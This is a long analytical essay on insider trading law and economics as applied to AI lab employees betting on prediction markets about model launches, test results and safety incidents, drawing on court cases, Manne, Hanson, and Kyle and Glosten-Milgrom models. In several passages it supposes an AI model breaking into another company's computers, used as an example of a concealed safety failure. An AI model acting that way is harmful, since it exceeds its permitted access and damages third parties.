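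Prosecutors seem to have written the Google complaint with this ruling in mind. They allege that Google spends heavily on Year in Search, and that a coordinated, secret launch attracts users and advertisers. Spagnuolo's lawyers could reasonably ask what Google lost from its own accidental early release. The tool's availability to every employee doesn't help the prosecution much either, although information can remain a valuable secret when an employer shares it with all its staff.

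A lab's launch date resembles the newspaper's columns in *Carpenter*, because the lab plans advertising around it and would not want competitors to know it. Unpublished test scores can also have commercial value, because they show which methods work.

A safety failure is harder to describe as an asset. Suppose an engineer learns that a model has broken into another company's computers, and bets that the lab will admit to a break-in by the end of the month. Details of how the model did it could be valuable to a competitor or a criminal, but the engineer only needs to know that it happened. The lab cannot sell or build on that fact, and has reason to hide it mainly because customers and regulators would react badly.

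Prosecutors could answer that losing customers is commercial harm. The defense would say that the harm comes from people learning the truth about the product, not from the loss of something valuable. The defense seems to have the better argument under *Chastain*, at least about the bare fact, so wire fraud law may protect a lab's marketing plans better than its embarrassing secrets. No appeals court appears to have ruled on such a case.

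Even then, the engineer could be liable. As Sidley explains, commodities fraud does not require the information to be property, so Rule 180.1 would still apply if the contract were a swap. Prosecutors might also describe the secret as launch information, which is easier to call property. A bet that OpenAI's Astra model would be late, for example, would have used launch information, whatever caused the delay.

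Government secrets raise a similar problem. Hughes Hubbard's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* discusses whether plans for a military operation are property. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), the Second Circuit held that a health agency's confidential regulatory plans were not property. Van Dyke's lawyers also argued that the bets had no identifiable victim. At the October hearing, one of them, Zach Intrater, asked, "Who does he pay restitution to?" According to Fisher, Garnett saw a government official's use of classified information as the core of the alleged crime.

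### Shares in the labs and in other companies

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, so the classical theory now applies to its staff in the ordinary way. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 bans fraud in buying or selling any security. An Anthropic employee who sells shares while knowing of a serious unannounced incident deceives the buyer. The company's permission would not make the sale lawful, because the employee owes the duty to shareholders. The rule also covers shares in private companies, so it applies to an OpenAI employee who sells stock in a private deal.

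The secret must be material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. A canceled flagship model would almost certainly qualify. A test failure that engineers fixed in a day might not, even if it worried safety researchers, because investors care about the company's value and not directly about public danger.

Most listed companies let employees trade during set periods after earnings reports, when the public has fresh financial information. This works less well at a lab, whose engineers may learn something important on any day. An employee can instead use a preset trading plan under Rule 10b5-1. The employee sets up the plan in good faith, while holding no material secret, and fixes in advance the amounts, prices and dates of the trades, or a formula for them. The first trade comes at least 30 days later, or at least 90 for directors and officers. The broker then carries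 out the plan regardless of what the employee has since learned.

Before its listing, Anthropic was considering whether to require rank-and-file staff as well as executives to sell through such plans, Intelligize reported. The plans protect employees from suspicion by separating when they sell from what they know. For the same reason, the public can learn almost nothing from those sales. Intelligize also points out that a plan for selling Anthropic stock does not stop an employee from betting on a model release through Kalshi.

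An employee might also trade another company's shares. In *SEC v. Panuwat*, the regulator sued Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation. In 2016 Panuwat learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, and within minutes he bought options on Incyte, a similar company whose shares were likely to rise on the news. The shares rose, and Panuwat made about $107,000. The information was not about Incyte, but Medivation's policy barred employees from using company secrets to trade the shares of other public companies. In 2024 a jury in San Francisco found Panuwat liable for insider trading.

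The theory, often called shadow trading, could matter a great deal at AI labs. An engineer who knows that the next model can do the work of an expensive software product could bet against the company that sells it, and one who has seen a plan for a new data center could buy shares in a chip supplier. One jury verdict does not bind other courts, and much depended on the wording of Medivation's policy. A lab that wants to rely on *Panuwat* would do well to write a similarly broad one. (Employees who only pass on a tip raise a further question, which the Supreme Court addressed in *Dirks v. SEC*.)

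### The betting sites' rules and proposed laws

The betting sites can enforce their own bans on insider trading without proving fraud. Garnett pointed out at the October hearing that everyone who uses Polymarket has agreed to its ban. Breaking that promise is not in itself a federal crime, but a site can fine or suspend the user and pass the trading records to prosecutors. Polymarket says it flagged Van Dyke's trades to the authorities. Kalshi is a federally regulated exchange, and Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* notes that such exchanges have their own duty to monitor trading.

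Congress and the states have focused on people in government. In January 2026, days after the Maduro bets, Representative Ritchie Torres proposed a bill that would stop federal officials from trading event contracts on inside information. California, Illinois and New York have banned their own state employees from doing so, according to the law firm Lowenstein. None of these measures is aimed at engineers at private AI companies.

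Other bills would ban whole categories of contract, including those on sports. The CFTC can already refuse contracts on war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In March 2026 it asked for public comment on possible new rules for prediction markets. Depending on how the agency uses its power to refuse contracts, a contract on whether an AI model will hack into a company might count as a bet on illegal activity, in which case US exchanges could not offer it to anyone, insider or not.

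## The case for letting insiders trade

Lawyers and economists were defending insider trading decades before anyone could bet on an AI model, though they had company shares in mind.

### Henry Manne's argument

Henry Manne, an American law professor, argued in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966) that insiders' trades improve prices and that the profits are a good way to pay people who create something new.

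Suppose a share sells for $50 but would sell for $60 if investors knew about a discovery in the company's laboratory. If insiders don't trade, the price stays near $50 until the announcement and then jumps, but if they buy, it starts rising earlier and more gradually as the news spreads. Baum (1967), in a *Book Review* for the *Duke Law Journal*, saw some merit in this argument but noted that Manne had shown it only in the abstract.

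The obvious worry is that insider trading harms the shareholder who sells to an insider at $53. Manne's answer depended on why that person was selling. Someone who needed cash that week would have sold anyway and gets $53 instead of $50, but someone who sold only because the price had risen misses the rest of the gain. Manne acknowledged this loss but thought it fell mostly on short-term traders, and that long-term investors had little to fear. Manne's later *Insider Trading and Property Rights in New Information* (1985) argues that insider trading harms no shareholder at all, because the seller would not learn the secret under a ban either.

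This defense works less well for event contracts. Many people own shares for reasons unrelated to secrets, such as saving for retirement, and they can gain when the price rises early. Almost everyone who holds a contract on a model's release date is betting on that date, and every dollar an insider wins comes from another trader.

Manne argued that insider trading was a good way to reward innovators. A company cannot know in advance who will have the next important idea, so a salary or a stock option will rarely match what the idea turns out to be worth. An innovator who can buy shares before the news comes out earns more from a more valuable discovery. Manne still held this view 45 years later, in *Entrepreneurship, Compensation, and the Corporation* (2011).

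Baum objected that a new drug is worth little until it has passed years of clinical tests, so an innovator who trades early profits from a guess. Baum's second objection was that other people in the company will hear the news and trade on it, although they discovered nothing. This applies strongly to AI labs. Any employee could open the search data in the Google case, and reading a launch date off a calendar requires no special skill. Labs can also pay researchers in shares, so the argument about prices is more useful to anyone who wants lab employees to bet.

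Most of Manne's examples concerned good news, while a safety incident is bad news. He thought insiders should be free to profit from bad news too, but he considered it less important because it comes less often, develops more slowly and often affects a whole industry, and because entrepreneurs would rather create good news. Lambert (2009), in *A Middle Ground on Insider Trading*, gives bad news more weight. He would treat trades that lower a price differently from trades that raise it, because insiders who sell can warn others that a share is overvalued. Companies usually announce successes without much prompting, so if trading is needed to reveal any secrets, they are more likely to be embarrassing ones.

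Manne later extended the argument beyond innovators. In a passage reproduced in Truth on the Market's *Henry Manne on Behavioral Finance & Insider Trading* (2006), he encouraged assembly-line workers, administrative assistants, accountants and salespeople to trade on whatever they know. Each holds a small piece of information, and the price combines the pieces. He expected this to do far more for American investors than disclosure rules and insider trading laws.

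Manne made an exception for government officials, whom he called "another story". In 1966 he had wanted tighter controls on officials who might know, for example, which company was about to win a government contract. He also excluded anyone whose contract or other legal duty forbids trading. Given the company's policy, even Manne's rule would not let an OpenAI engineer bet on its secrets.

### Leaving the choice to the company

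Dennis Carlton and Daniel Fischel built on that idea of private agreement in *The Regulation of Insider Trading* (1983). They treated the right to trade on a company's secrets as property, which the company and its employees can assign by contract like any other part of a pay package. According to the Coase theorem, if the two sides can bargain easily, the right should end up with whoever values it most, no matter whom the law first gives it to.

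Suppose the right to trade is worth $50,000 a year to an engineer and costs the company's shareholders $30,000. The company can allow the trading and pay the engineer $40,000 less, which leaves both sides $10,000 better off. If the trading would cost shareholders $80,000, the company will forbid it, since the engineer wouldn't give up $80,000 in pay for a right worth $50,000. A legal ban would also stop the trading in the first case, even though both sides would gain from allowing it.

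Manne's best evidence for this view was that few companies banned insider trading before regulators took up the matter, though they were free to. He took this as a sign that the practice did shareholders little harm. In *Insider Trading* (2006), he still found it hard to believe that executives, directors and controlling shareholders would have kept quiet about something that was hurting their companies.

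They might have kept quiet because they were the ones making money. Companies might also have thought a ban impossible to enforce. Manne doubted the second explanation, since a company can spot repeated heavy trading by its own staff at least as well as a regulator can. He also pointed out that no regulator can stop insiders from using a secret in the simplest way, by not selling. An Anthropic employee who planned to sell shares in May but keeps them because of a promising training run has profited from inside information without trading.

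The AI labs that have spoken publicly forbid employees to trade on inside information, and anyone who defends such trading on grounds of freedom of contract has to accept those bans. A lab also has no reason to count the benefit to outsiders when it decides whether to allow trading. If an employee's bet would alert a regulator to a dangerous model, the public would gain but the lab would be harmed, so it would ban such bets in the employment contract. Anyone who wants to let employees bet on a lab's failures therefore needs a reason to override the lab's wishes.

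### How far one insider moves a price

Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) contains the standard model of how much of an insider's secret gets into a price. In the model, one insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth, while "noise traders" buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers, who stand ready to trade with everyone, see only the total of all orders and cannot tell who placed them. Competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of the share's value, so they break even on average.

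Say everyone expects the share to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $10, so the true value falls between $90 and $110 about two thirds of the time. The noise traders' net orders average zero, with a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. The insider learns that the share is worth $120.

Buying raises the price, so the insider has to decide when to stop. In this example each share bought adds $0.0005 to the price, or $5 for every 10,000 shares.

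| Shares the insider buys | Average price | Insider's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $105 | $150,000 |
| 20,000 | $110 | $200,000 |
| 30,000 | $115 | $150,000 |
| 40,000 | $120 | $0 |

The insider does best by buying 20,000 shares. He or she pays an average of $110 each for shares worth $120, and so expects to make $200,000. Buying enough to push the price to $120 would leave no profit.

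Market makers arrive at the $0.0005 by estimating how much of an order comes from the insider. The insider does best by buying a number of shares equal to the gap between the true value and the expected value, multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. Here the ratio is 10,000 divided by 10, so the insider buys 1,000 shares for each dollar of the gap. Market makers know this, so if they were sure that an order for 20,000 shares came entirely from the insider, they would conclude that the share was worth $20 more. But the insider's orders and the noise traders' orders vary by the same amount, so the market makers attribute half of any order to information and raise the price by $10, or $0.0005 for each share ordered.

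The halfway result does not depend on these numbers. If noise trading doubles, the insider buys 40,000 shares, the average price is still $110 and the expected profit doubles to $400,000. *The Privacy Subsidy* (2026) extends the result to venues that deliberately blur the orders market makers see. The insider trades more because the blurring helps hide their orders, and the price still moves halfway.

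Half is an average, and on any one day the noise traders can push the price several dollars either way. If the price reaches $110, that is already the market makers' best estimate of the true value given the orders, so an observer has no reason to infer that the true value is $120. With repeated trading, however, the insider spreads purchases over time and more of the secret gets into the price. Kyle showed that when trading is continuous, the price reflects all of it by the end.

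The insider in the model doesn't worry about dismissal or prison. A real employee who fears either will probably buy less, to avoid notice, and so move the price less. A supporter of tradable disclosure can therefore fairly argue that the small, secret bets around recent launches understate what prices would reveal if betting were legal. But the model also requires noise traders who keep trading despite their losses. Averaged over everything the insider might learn, the insider makes a profit of $50,000, all of it from the noise traders. If their losses drive them out of the market (the problem of adverse selection), the insider has no other trades to hide among and no reason to trade.

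### Robin Hanson on accuracy and secrets

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has promoted prediction markets for nearly 40 years. His paper *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007) focuses mainly on markets inside companies. Managers guard what they know because it gives them power, and people asked on a form whether a project will finish on time can lie. A market rewards people for being right. The most valuable questions, such as whether a merger would raise the share price, are also the most sensitive. If all employees could see the market's forecast, insider trading law would treat them all as insiders.

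Like Carlton and Fischel, Hanson preferred to let each company decide, but he called this politically infeasible for the time being. His alternative was to make well-informed traders announce each trade in advance. He thought an hour's notice might be enough in a busy market.

At an AI lab, an employee who knew that a launch would be late might have to post a notice of a plan to buy 10,000 contracts on a delay. Other traders would see that an insider planned to buy and change their prices first. The employee would make much less money, but the public would learn more, because a notice from an insider is much easier to interpret than an unexplained jump in price. The notice might not need to name the employee, but if only five people knew about a failed test, the employer could probably work out who posted it, and the smaller profit might not be worth that risk.

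By 2026 Hanson was defending trading by insiders on public betting sites. "You want them trading," he told Fortune in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (Roytburg, 2026). "The purpose of the market is to inform decisions." The article gives the example of an anonymous Polymarket trader who made about $300,000 in the final hours of the Biden administration by correctly betting on four presidential pardons.

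In the Cato Institute interview *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explains why he would not simply copy the insider trading rules for shares. He says regulators restricted insider trading because they cared more about getting people to buy shares than about accurate prices. A prediction market exists to produce an accurate forecast, so it matters less if allowing insiders to trade scares some traders away. He compares the market to a poker table, where a player who cannot identify the fool should leave.

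Hanson's own account of manipulation complicates this. He divides traders into wolves, who know something, and sheep, who trade for other reasons, and says that more sheep attract more wolves, which makes prices more accurate. On that view, a market that drives sheep away should become less accurate. His long-term solution is for people who want the information to pay for it by subsidizing the market, so that insiders no longer need sheep to trade against.

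He thinks organizations have legitimate reasons to keep some secrets and the public has legitimate reasons to learn others. "I don't think we should go to either extreme on the spectrum," he told Roytburg. He accepts that organizations may protect secrets by contract and that the law may punish the theft of information. But he objects to the CFTC's Rule 180.1, which he says covers everyone who has promised to keep a secret.

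Hanson proposes judging prediction markets by the standard we apply to journalism. Reporters have won fame by publishing what organizations wanted to hide, and most people approve. If a law bars government employees from betting because they might reveal secrets, he argues, it should also bar them from talking to reporters. That standard would seem to let OpenAI fire an employee who bets on a launch, just as it could fire one who leaks the date to a newspaper, but it would be hard to justify imprisoning only the one who bets.

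The comparison is useful because it makes critics explain what is special about a bet. They can answer that a reporter can question a source, ask the company for a response and hold back a detail that would help an attacker, and that the source normally makes no money. Hanson acknowledges a related problem he calls sabotage, which is that paying people for information about the world also rewards them for changing it. He replies that journalists and academics face the same temptation, and that it is stronger in markets because markets are better at turning money into effort. That reply is less reassuring when the people betting are also training the model.

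### Prices as a window into AI labs

Strawberry Calm, in the forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, applies the argument to AI labs. Prediction markets combine public information and draw out private information from insiders, so they could help keep the public and policymakers aware of what is happening inside the labs. Strawberry Calm suggests subsidizing the markets that matter most.

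A price could be useful here even if it proves nothing. Suppose a contract on whether a lab will delay its next model rises from $0.10 to $0.60 in an afternoon. Without any insider having to come forward by name, a reporter can call the lab, a customer can postpone a purchase, and a regulator with the power to demand test results can ask for them that day instead of waiting for the next scheduled report. A bet can also help outsiders judge how strongly insiders believe something. If the lab employees who told Axios of their fears about unreleased models had bet their savings on a release being canceled, the price would have given some indication of how sure they were.

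The post argues that politicians respond to prices, and cites Joe Biden's replacement as the Democratic candidate in 2024. Prices may have added pressure, but it is hard to say how much, because Biden's poor debate performance was on live television and party leaders could also consult polls and worried donors.

Strawberry Calm acknowledges several difficulties. Some lab information is dangerous and should not leak, and people who expect leaks may change their behavior for the worse, perhaps by not writing things down. Lab employees might also grow richer at everyone else's expense, since they have both the secrets and the best AI systems to trade with.

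Prices are also less reliable for contracts on the largest risks. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so a trader who expects extinction has no reason to buy the contract. Less extreme forecasts can distort prices too. If traders expect AI to push interest rates to 20% a year, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in five years is worth only about $0.40 today, and a reader who took that price as a probability would think a certain event had a 40% chance of happening. These problems matter much less for contracts that end next month, the kind traders already use to bet on launches.

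### The Equity Funding fraud

The best historical example of a falling share price leading to an examination of a company's books is the Equity Funding insurance fraud, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983). On 6 March 1973, Ronald Secrist, a former officer of Equity Funding of America, told an analyst named Raymond Dirks that fraud had vastly inflated the company's reported assets. Secrist said that employees had already made similar charges to regulators and nothing had happened. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had received allegations about the company's accounts as early as 1971.

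Dirks went to the company's headquarters in Los Angeles. Senior managers denied everything, but some employees confirmed the charges. Dirks urged the *Wall Street Journal*'s bureau chief there to write about the fraud. The bureau chief declined, doubting that anything so large could have gone unnoticed and fearing a libel suit. Dirks also talked openly to clients and other investors. Neither Dirks nor his firm owned the shares, but five investment advisers who heard the story sold more than $16 million worth.

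Over two weeks the share price fell from $26 to less than $15, and on 27 March the New York Stock Exchange halted trading. California's insurance authorities then seized the company's records and found evidence of the fraud. The SEC filed a complaint and the *Journal* published its front-page story only after that. A grand jury later indicted 22 people, all of whom pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial.

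Secrist seems to have intended Dirks's clients to sell so that the price would collapse and the authorities would have to react, as Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in his dissent in *Dirks v. Securities & Exchange Commission*.

The SEC censured Dirks for passing on inside information to people who then sold, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that someone who receives a tip must refrain from trading only if the insider broke a duty to shareholders by giving it, and the recipient knew or should have known this. Whether the insider broke a duty depends largely on whether the insider gained personally from the tip. Secrist wanted to expose a fraud, so he had not broken his duty to shareholders, and neither had Dirks.

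Supporters of tradable disclosure can point out that investors' selling succeeded within weeks where the press and the regulators had failed. People also had a reason to pass the story on, because clients could avoid a loss if they believed it and sold. But the buyers of those $16 million of shares took the loss instead, and the company soon went into receivership.

The decision offers little protection to a lab employee who wants to bet. Secrist made no trades, and the Court excused the tip because he had nothing to gain from it. A former Anthropic employee who told an analyst about a concealed disaster purely to expose it would be in a similar position under the law on share trading, unless they had first bet against the shares. Even without a bet, a confidentiality agreement might cause separate trouble. Investors also believed the story partly because Dirks could tell them what the fraud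 was and had found employees to confirm it, whereas an anonymous bet would have lowered the price without any explanation.

### Investing on general knowledge

Former lab employees can already lawfully trade on some of what they know. People who leave a job may keep using their skills and general understanding of the industry, though they usually still have to protect their former employer's secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting very rapid progress in AI, and founded an investment fund of the same name. An investor can have a well-informed opinion about how many chips and how much electricity AI will need without knowing any lab's unannounced plans.

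Anyone could read Aschenbrenner's essays and invest according to whether they agreed. Large fund managers in the United States also have to publish many of their shareholdings every quarter, so other investors can see some of what they have bought. This gets a good deal of expert judgment into prices with no breach of trust. It works well for broad questions, such as whether demand for computing power will keep growing. But investors would not learn this way that a particular model failed a safety test last week, because a former employee who heard about the failure from friends still at the lab would again be subject to the rules on tips.

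## The case for keeping the ban

Opponents of insider betting say it takes something from the lab, can drive ordinary traders out of the market, and cheats the people on the other side of the bet. Each objection concerns a different victim, so answering one often doesn't answer the others.

### The lab's secret

Companies spend money on making discoveries because they expect to profit from them. An employee who trades on a discovery takes some of that profit and may give the secret away by moving the price. A company that expects this has less reason to pay for the next discovery. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, consider this a much better reason than fairness to ban insider trading in shares.

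One of their examples is the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur, which had found a huge body of ore and wanted to buy the surrounding land before the owners learned why. Employees who knew about the ore bought the company's shares. Their purchases could have tipped off the landowners, who could then have charged more for land that the company's exploration had made valuable.

A lab could suffer in a similar way. If a contract on a December release jumped from $0.10 to $0.60, a competitor might bring its own launch forward or cut its prices that week. Macey and Enriques think this kind of harm is rare on prediction markets, where most contracts have nothing to do with a company's plans. But they make an exception for contracts on particular corporate events, such as whether SpaceX and Tesla will merge, and say these may deserve as much scrutiny as share trading. A contract on a lab's next model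 seems to fall within this exception.

The argument also extends to safety testing, because a lab decides for itself how hard to look for problems. If any failed test might be reflected in a public price by the evening, managers could respond by running fewer tests or telling fewer people the results. It is hard to say how much they would cut back. Labs also need tests to know whether a product works, and customers and regulators ask for the results.

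The usual reply, in the spirit of Manne and Hanson, is that the public may want to know exactly what the company wants to hide. A property right in information is much easier to defend for a training method that cost a lab $50 million to develop than for the fact that a model has broken into the computers of someone who doesn't know about it.

The reply works less well for secrets that are about to come out anyway. In October 2025, a contract on the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize rose from about two cents to more than seventy in the hours before the announcement. Macey and Enriques say the system worked as it should, and that anything troubling about the case concerns how the Norwegian institution guarded its information. But the public only learned the winner's name a few hours early, which is a small benefit to weigh against a leak. Most of the suspicious bets on AI models have also been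 on news that was about to come out. The lab therefore has the strongest claim to secrecy over launch dates, which employees can easily bet on, and the weakest over concealed dangers, which they mostly can't.

### How insiders can empty a market

Kyle's model assumes that ordinary traders keep trading. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) show what trading costs these traders and when they stop.

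In their model, a dealer posts one price for selling a contract and another for buying it. Customers arrive one at a time, and each can buy one contract, sell one or leave. The dealer has no expenses. Like Kyle's market makers, the dealer breaks even on average and can't tell which customers have inside information.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a lab releases its model this month, and the odds are even. Of every 100 customers who come to a dealer to trade it, 40 know whether the lab will release the model. The other 60 don't, and half of them buy and half sell whatever the price. If the lab is going to release the model, the 40 insiders and 30 of the others will want to buy, which makes 70 buyers. If it isn't, only 30 will. Since the two cases are equally likely, 70% of the people who ask to buy will be right, so the dealer has to charge them $0.70 to break even. By the same reasoning,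 the dealer can pay sellers only $0.30, a gap of 40 cents.

The gap always equals the share of informed traders. Call that share *a* and the dealer's selling price *A*. The dealer breaks even when the expected loss to insiders equals the expected gain from everyone else:

*a* × ½ × (1 − *A*) = (1 − *a*) × ½ × (*A* − ½)

The solution is *A* = (1 + *a*)/2. The matching buying price is (1 − *a*)/2, so the gap between the two prices is *a*. With 5% informed traders the gap is 5 cents, and with 40% it is 40 cents.

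The 60 ordinary traders pay for this. Each loses 20 cents on average, by buying at $0.70 or selling at $0.30 when the contract is worth $0.50 to someone without inside information. Their losses total $12, which equals what the 40 insiders gain at 30 cents each.

If outsiders will trade at any price, the market never closes, however many insiders there are. Glosten and Milgrom also consider outsiders who are sensitive to price. In the version used here, half of them would buy at $0.50, a quarter at $0.75 and nobody at $1. Likewise, half would sell at $0.50, a quarter at $0.25 and nobody at $0. The same even-odds contract then gives these results.

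| Informed traders | Gap if others trade at any price | Gap if others respond to the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| 20% | 20 cents | 25 cents |
| 40% | 40 cents | 67 cents |
| 50% | 50 cents | No trade |

A wider gap drives away some ordinary traders, so insiders make up a larger share of the remaining traders, and the dealer has to widen the gap again. Once half of the arriving customers are insiders, the dealer would have to charge $1 for a contract that pays at most $1. Trading then stops until the insiders leave or the news comes out some other way.

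This is a problem for supporters of tradable disclosure, because insiders can't move the price if they can't trade. But if the market survives, prices reflect inside information sooner when more of the traders are insiders. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, when insiders are few and outsiders trade at any price, doubling the insiders' share from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the initial bid-ask gap, but prices absorb nearly everything the insiders know in about a quarter of the time.

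Real dealers seem to cope better than the model predicts. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) uses 41.6 million trades on Kalshi to compare contracts about a single company or person, where a few people may know the answer, with contracts on broader questions such as inflation or share indexes, where probably nobody does. The average gap between buying and selling prices was about 6 cents, enough to cover dealers' losses if roughly 6% of traders in an even-odds market were informed. Yet dealers made 1.91 cents per contract on single companies and people, more than twice the 0.82 cents they made on the broader questions.

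The traders who posted prices made this money because ordinary traders paid too much for "Yes". Among contracts about one company or person, those priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time. In February 2026, members of a college fraternity reportedly learned from Jeff Bezos's stepson about the family's Super Bowl plans, and bet that Bezos would not attend. The price of "Yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30, but other people kept buying it, and the traders who had posted prices still finished $29,274 ahead. But they lost about $76,000 in a market on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call, after an executive said "Warner Brothers" and attentive listeners realized that this didn't count.

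So a market can survive a fair number of insiders if enough other people are too optimistic. But Kalshi's rules prohibited trading on nonpublic information throughout the period, even if the site did little to enforce them at first. These results come from a market in which insiders had some reason to be careful, and they don't tell us whether the optimists would stay if lab employees could bet openly. (The profit figures also leave out fees and assume that the people posting prices held their contracts until they paid out.)

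If the optimists did leave, a sponsor could cover the dealer's losses, as Hanson suggests. In the example with 40 insiders among 100 customers, a dealer who bought and sold at $0.50 would lose 50 cents to each insider and break even on everyone else, so the sponsor would owe $20. A 10-cent gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices would reduce that to $15. The dealer would also move the price once insiders began buying, so later trades would cost the sponsor less. Glosten and Milgrom blame part of the problem on the requirement that the dealer break even on every trade. They say everyone could be better off if the dealer took losses on some trades and made them up on others.

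Subsidizing the bets answers the economic objection well, since somebody can pay to correct the market failure, but it doesn't answer the objection about property. A charity or government agency that subsidized bets on a lab's secrets would knowingly be paying employees to break their promises. It might reasonably prefer to pay for documents, which explain much more than a price does.

Macey and Enriques are less worried about ordinary traders leaving. In the stock market, wide gaps between buying and selling prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money and for households to save. US public shares are worth roughly $60 trillion, while all outstanding contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi's US platforms come to less than $500 million and finance nothing. They argue that a casual bettor who stays away loses some entertainment. The sites earn fees on trades, so they have a reason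 to keep customers happy.

That seems too relaxed, given that Macey and Enriques also think a prediction market's only useful product is its price. *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem* argues that ordinary traders leave if there are too many insiders, but people learn little from the price if there are too few. The author suspects that some middle amount of insider trading would be best for society, but doubts that the sites can find it or that regulators would let them.

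### The person on the other side

Someone who bets on a launch date has almost no chance against an engineer who has seen the calendar, and many people think that is enough to justify a ban. American courts once took a similar view. In the 1968 Texas Gulf Sulphur case, a federal appeals court wrote that investors could expect "relatively equal access to material information."

Macey and Enriques call this a bad argument for shares and a worse one for prediction markets. One side of a trade nearly always knows more than the other. A rule of equal access also treats a trader who spent years on research the same as one who broke into a colleague's filing cabinet. The Supreme Court has since rejected the idea, so liability now depends on whether the trader broke a duty.

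Hanson answers in *Why Prediction Markets Need Insider Trading* (2026) that the only reason to trade is "if you think you have some information." But many people wrongly think they do. Bartlett and O'Hara call traders "quasi-informed" if they mistake an opinion about the outcome for knowledge. The sites encourage these traders. Kalshi, for example, has advertised with the slogan "everyone is an expert on something."

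Even without insiders, these people would probably still lose most of what they lose now. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) finds that cheap contracts on Kalshi pay very poor average returns, especially to people who accept a posted offer instead of making one. A ban on insider trading would not stop people from buying long shots at bad prices. Still, these traders' mistakes help fund insiders' profits, which Bartlett and O'Hara say is hard to reconcile with a well-functioning market.

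The complaint is more convincing when it concerns a broken promise. Kalshi and Polymarket both tell customers that insiders may not trade. A customer who relies on that and loses to a lab employee has a real grievance, even if knowing less than the other side is not a grievance in itself. A site could avoid the problem by announcing that it allows insiders to trade, but many customers might not want to trade against them.

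Fairness also affects how far a ban should reach. A duty rule applies only to insiders who have broken someone's trust, while a possession rule covers anyone who holds secret information. Bezos's plans belonged to him, and as Bartlett and O'Hara put it, "one cannot misappropriate from oneself." If the family shared the plans freely, the fraternity members may have broken no duty, though Kalshi's possession rule would in principle cover their bets. Bills in Congress also differ over which of the two rules to use.

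Bartlett and O'Hara take no side, but they point to a compromise used in share trading. Under SEC Rule 14e-3, someone who gets secret information about a tender offer (a public bid for a company's shares) from the bidder, the target or their agents may not trade the target's shares, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a duty. A similar rule for event contracts could bar bets based on information that came from the subject of the contract. It would cover an engineer's roommate who heard about a launch over dinner, and the regulator wouldn't have to establish why the engineer mentioned it.

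### Punishing the breach of trust

Two proposals from August 2026 would keep the ban on betting with secrets entrusted to the trader but let other well-informed people trade. Haugh, Holden and Turk (2026), who teach business law at Indiana University, set out a three-part framework in *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They want the legality of a trade to depend on where the trader's advantage came from.

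Haugh, Holden and Turk would ban manipulation, which means changing the event to win the bet. French authorities, for example, are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport's temperature sensor to win bets on the weather. The three would also ban trading on misappropriated information, such as when an employee makes money from confidential information about an unreleased product. They think all other trading should generally remain legal, however large the trader's advantage. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, a 21-year-old TikTok creator flew to San Francisco, timed rehearsals of the national anthem from outside the stadium, and reportedly made more than $50,000 betting on how long it would last. Haugh, Holden and Turk see this as the kind of effort the markets should reward.

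They think existing law, backed up by employers' policies and the sites' own rules, already covers most of the bad conduct.

The hardest cases involve people who both know and control the outcome. George Santos, a former congressman, bet on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. Nobody had entrusted him with that information, and Haugh, Holden and Turk accept that such a bet might make the price more accurate. They object if the trader bets and then changes the plan, or misleads other people about it. The CFTC found that Santos had posted misleading messages to move the price. In July it banned him from trading for three years and ordered him to surrender profits and pay penalties totaling about $35,000.

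The weakness of this approach is that it relies on catching people afterward and proving what they knew.

### Refusing to list the contract

Macey and Enriques agree with most of this, including that lawfully informed traders should be free to trade, but they would ban some contracts outright. They call a contract corruption-prone if its payout depends on something that traders can materially influence, directly or through people they influence.

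Macey and Enriques take insurance law as their model. A person may insure a spouse's life but not a stranger's, because someone who insured a stranger would gain from the death and lose nothing by it. Britain's Life Assurance Act of 1774 made such policies void, so courts don't have to wait for a murder and then establish the motive. Macey and Enriques argue that banning contracts on a referee's next call likewise removes the need to prove later why the referee made it.

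They propose that exchanges and the CFTC adopt a presumption against contracts on a single person's decision or choice of words, on results that depend on a source someone could tamper with, and on events that would do grave harm while offering little forecasting value. The abstract also includes events whose listing would create strong incentives to disclose confidential information. An exchange could overcome the presumption with safeguards such as clear rules for deciding the outcome, independent checks, limits on the size of bets and a ban on trading by participants in the event. Contracts that help people manage a real financial risk, such as those on interest rates, could stay.

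The CFTC proposed a rule in June 2026 that would make the possible misuse of inside information one factor in deciding whether to prohibit a contract. Macey and Enriques would drop that factor in most cases, since some traders will always know more than others. They would keep it where disclosure could do extraordinary harm, or where the people with inside information also control the result.

### A contract on the next model

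Haugh, Holden and Turk would probably let an exchange offer a contract that pays $1 if OpenAI releases its next major model by 31 December. An analyst could bet after studying OpenAI's past release dates, and so could a programmer who had noticed the new model's name in published code. An engineer who had seen the launch plan could not bet, nor could an outside tester who had promised to keep the schedule secret. A manager who bet on a delay and then held up the release would also be guilty of manipulation.

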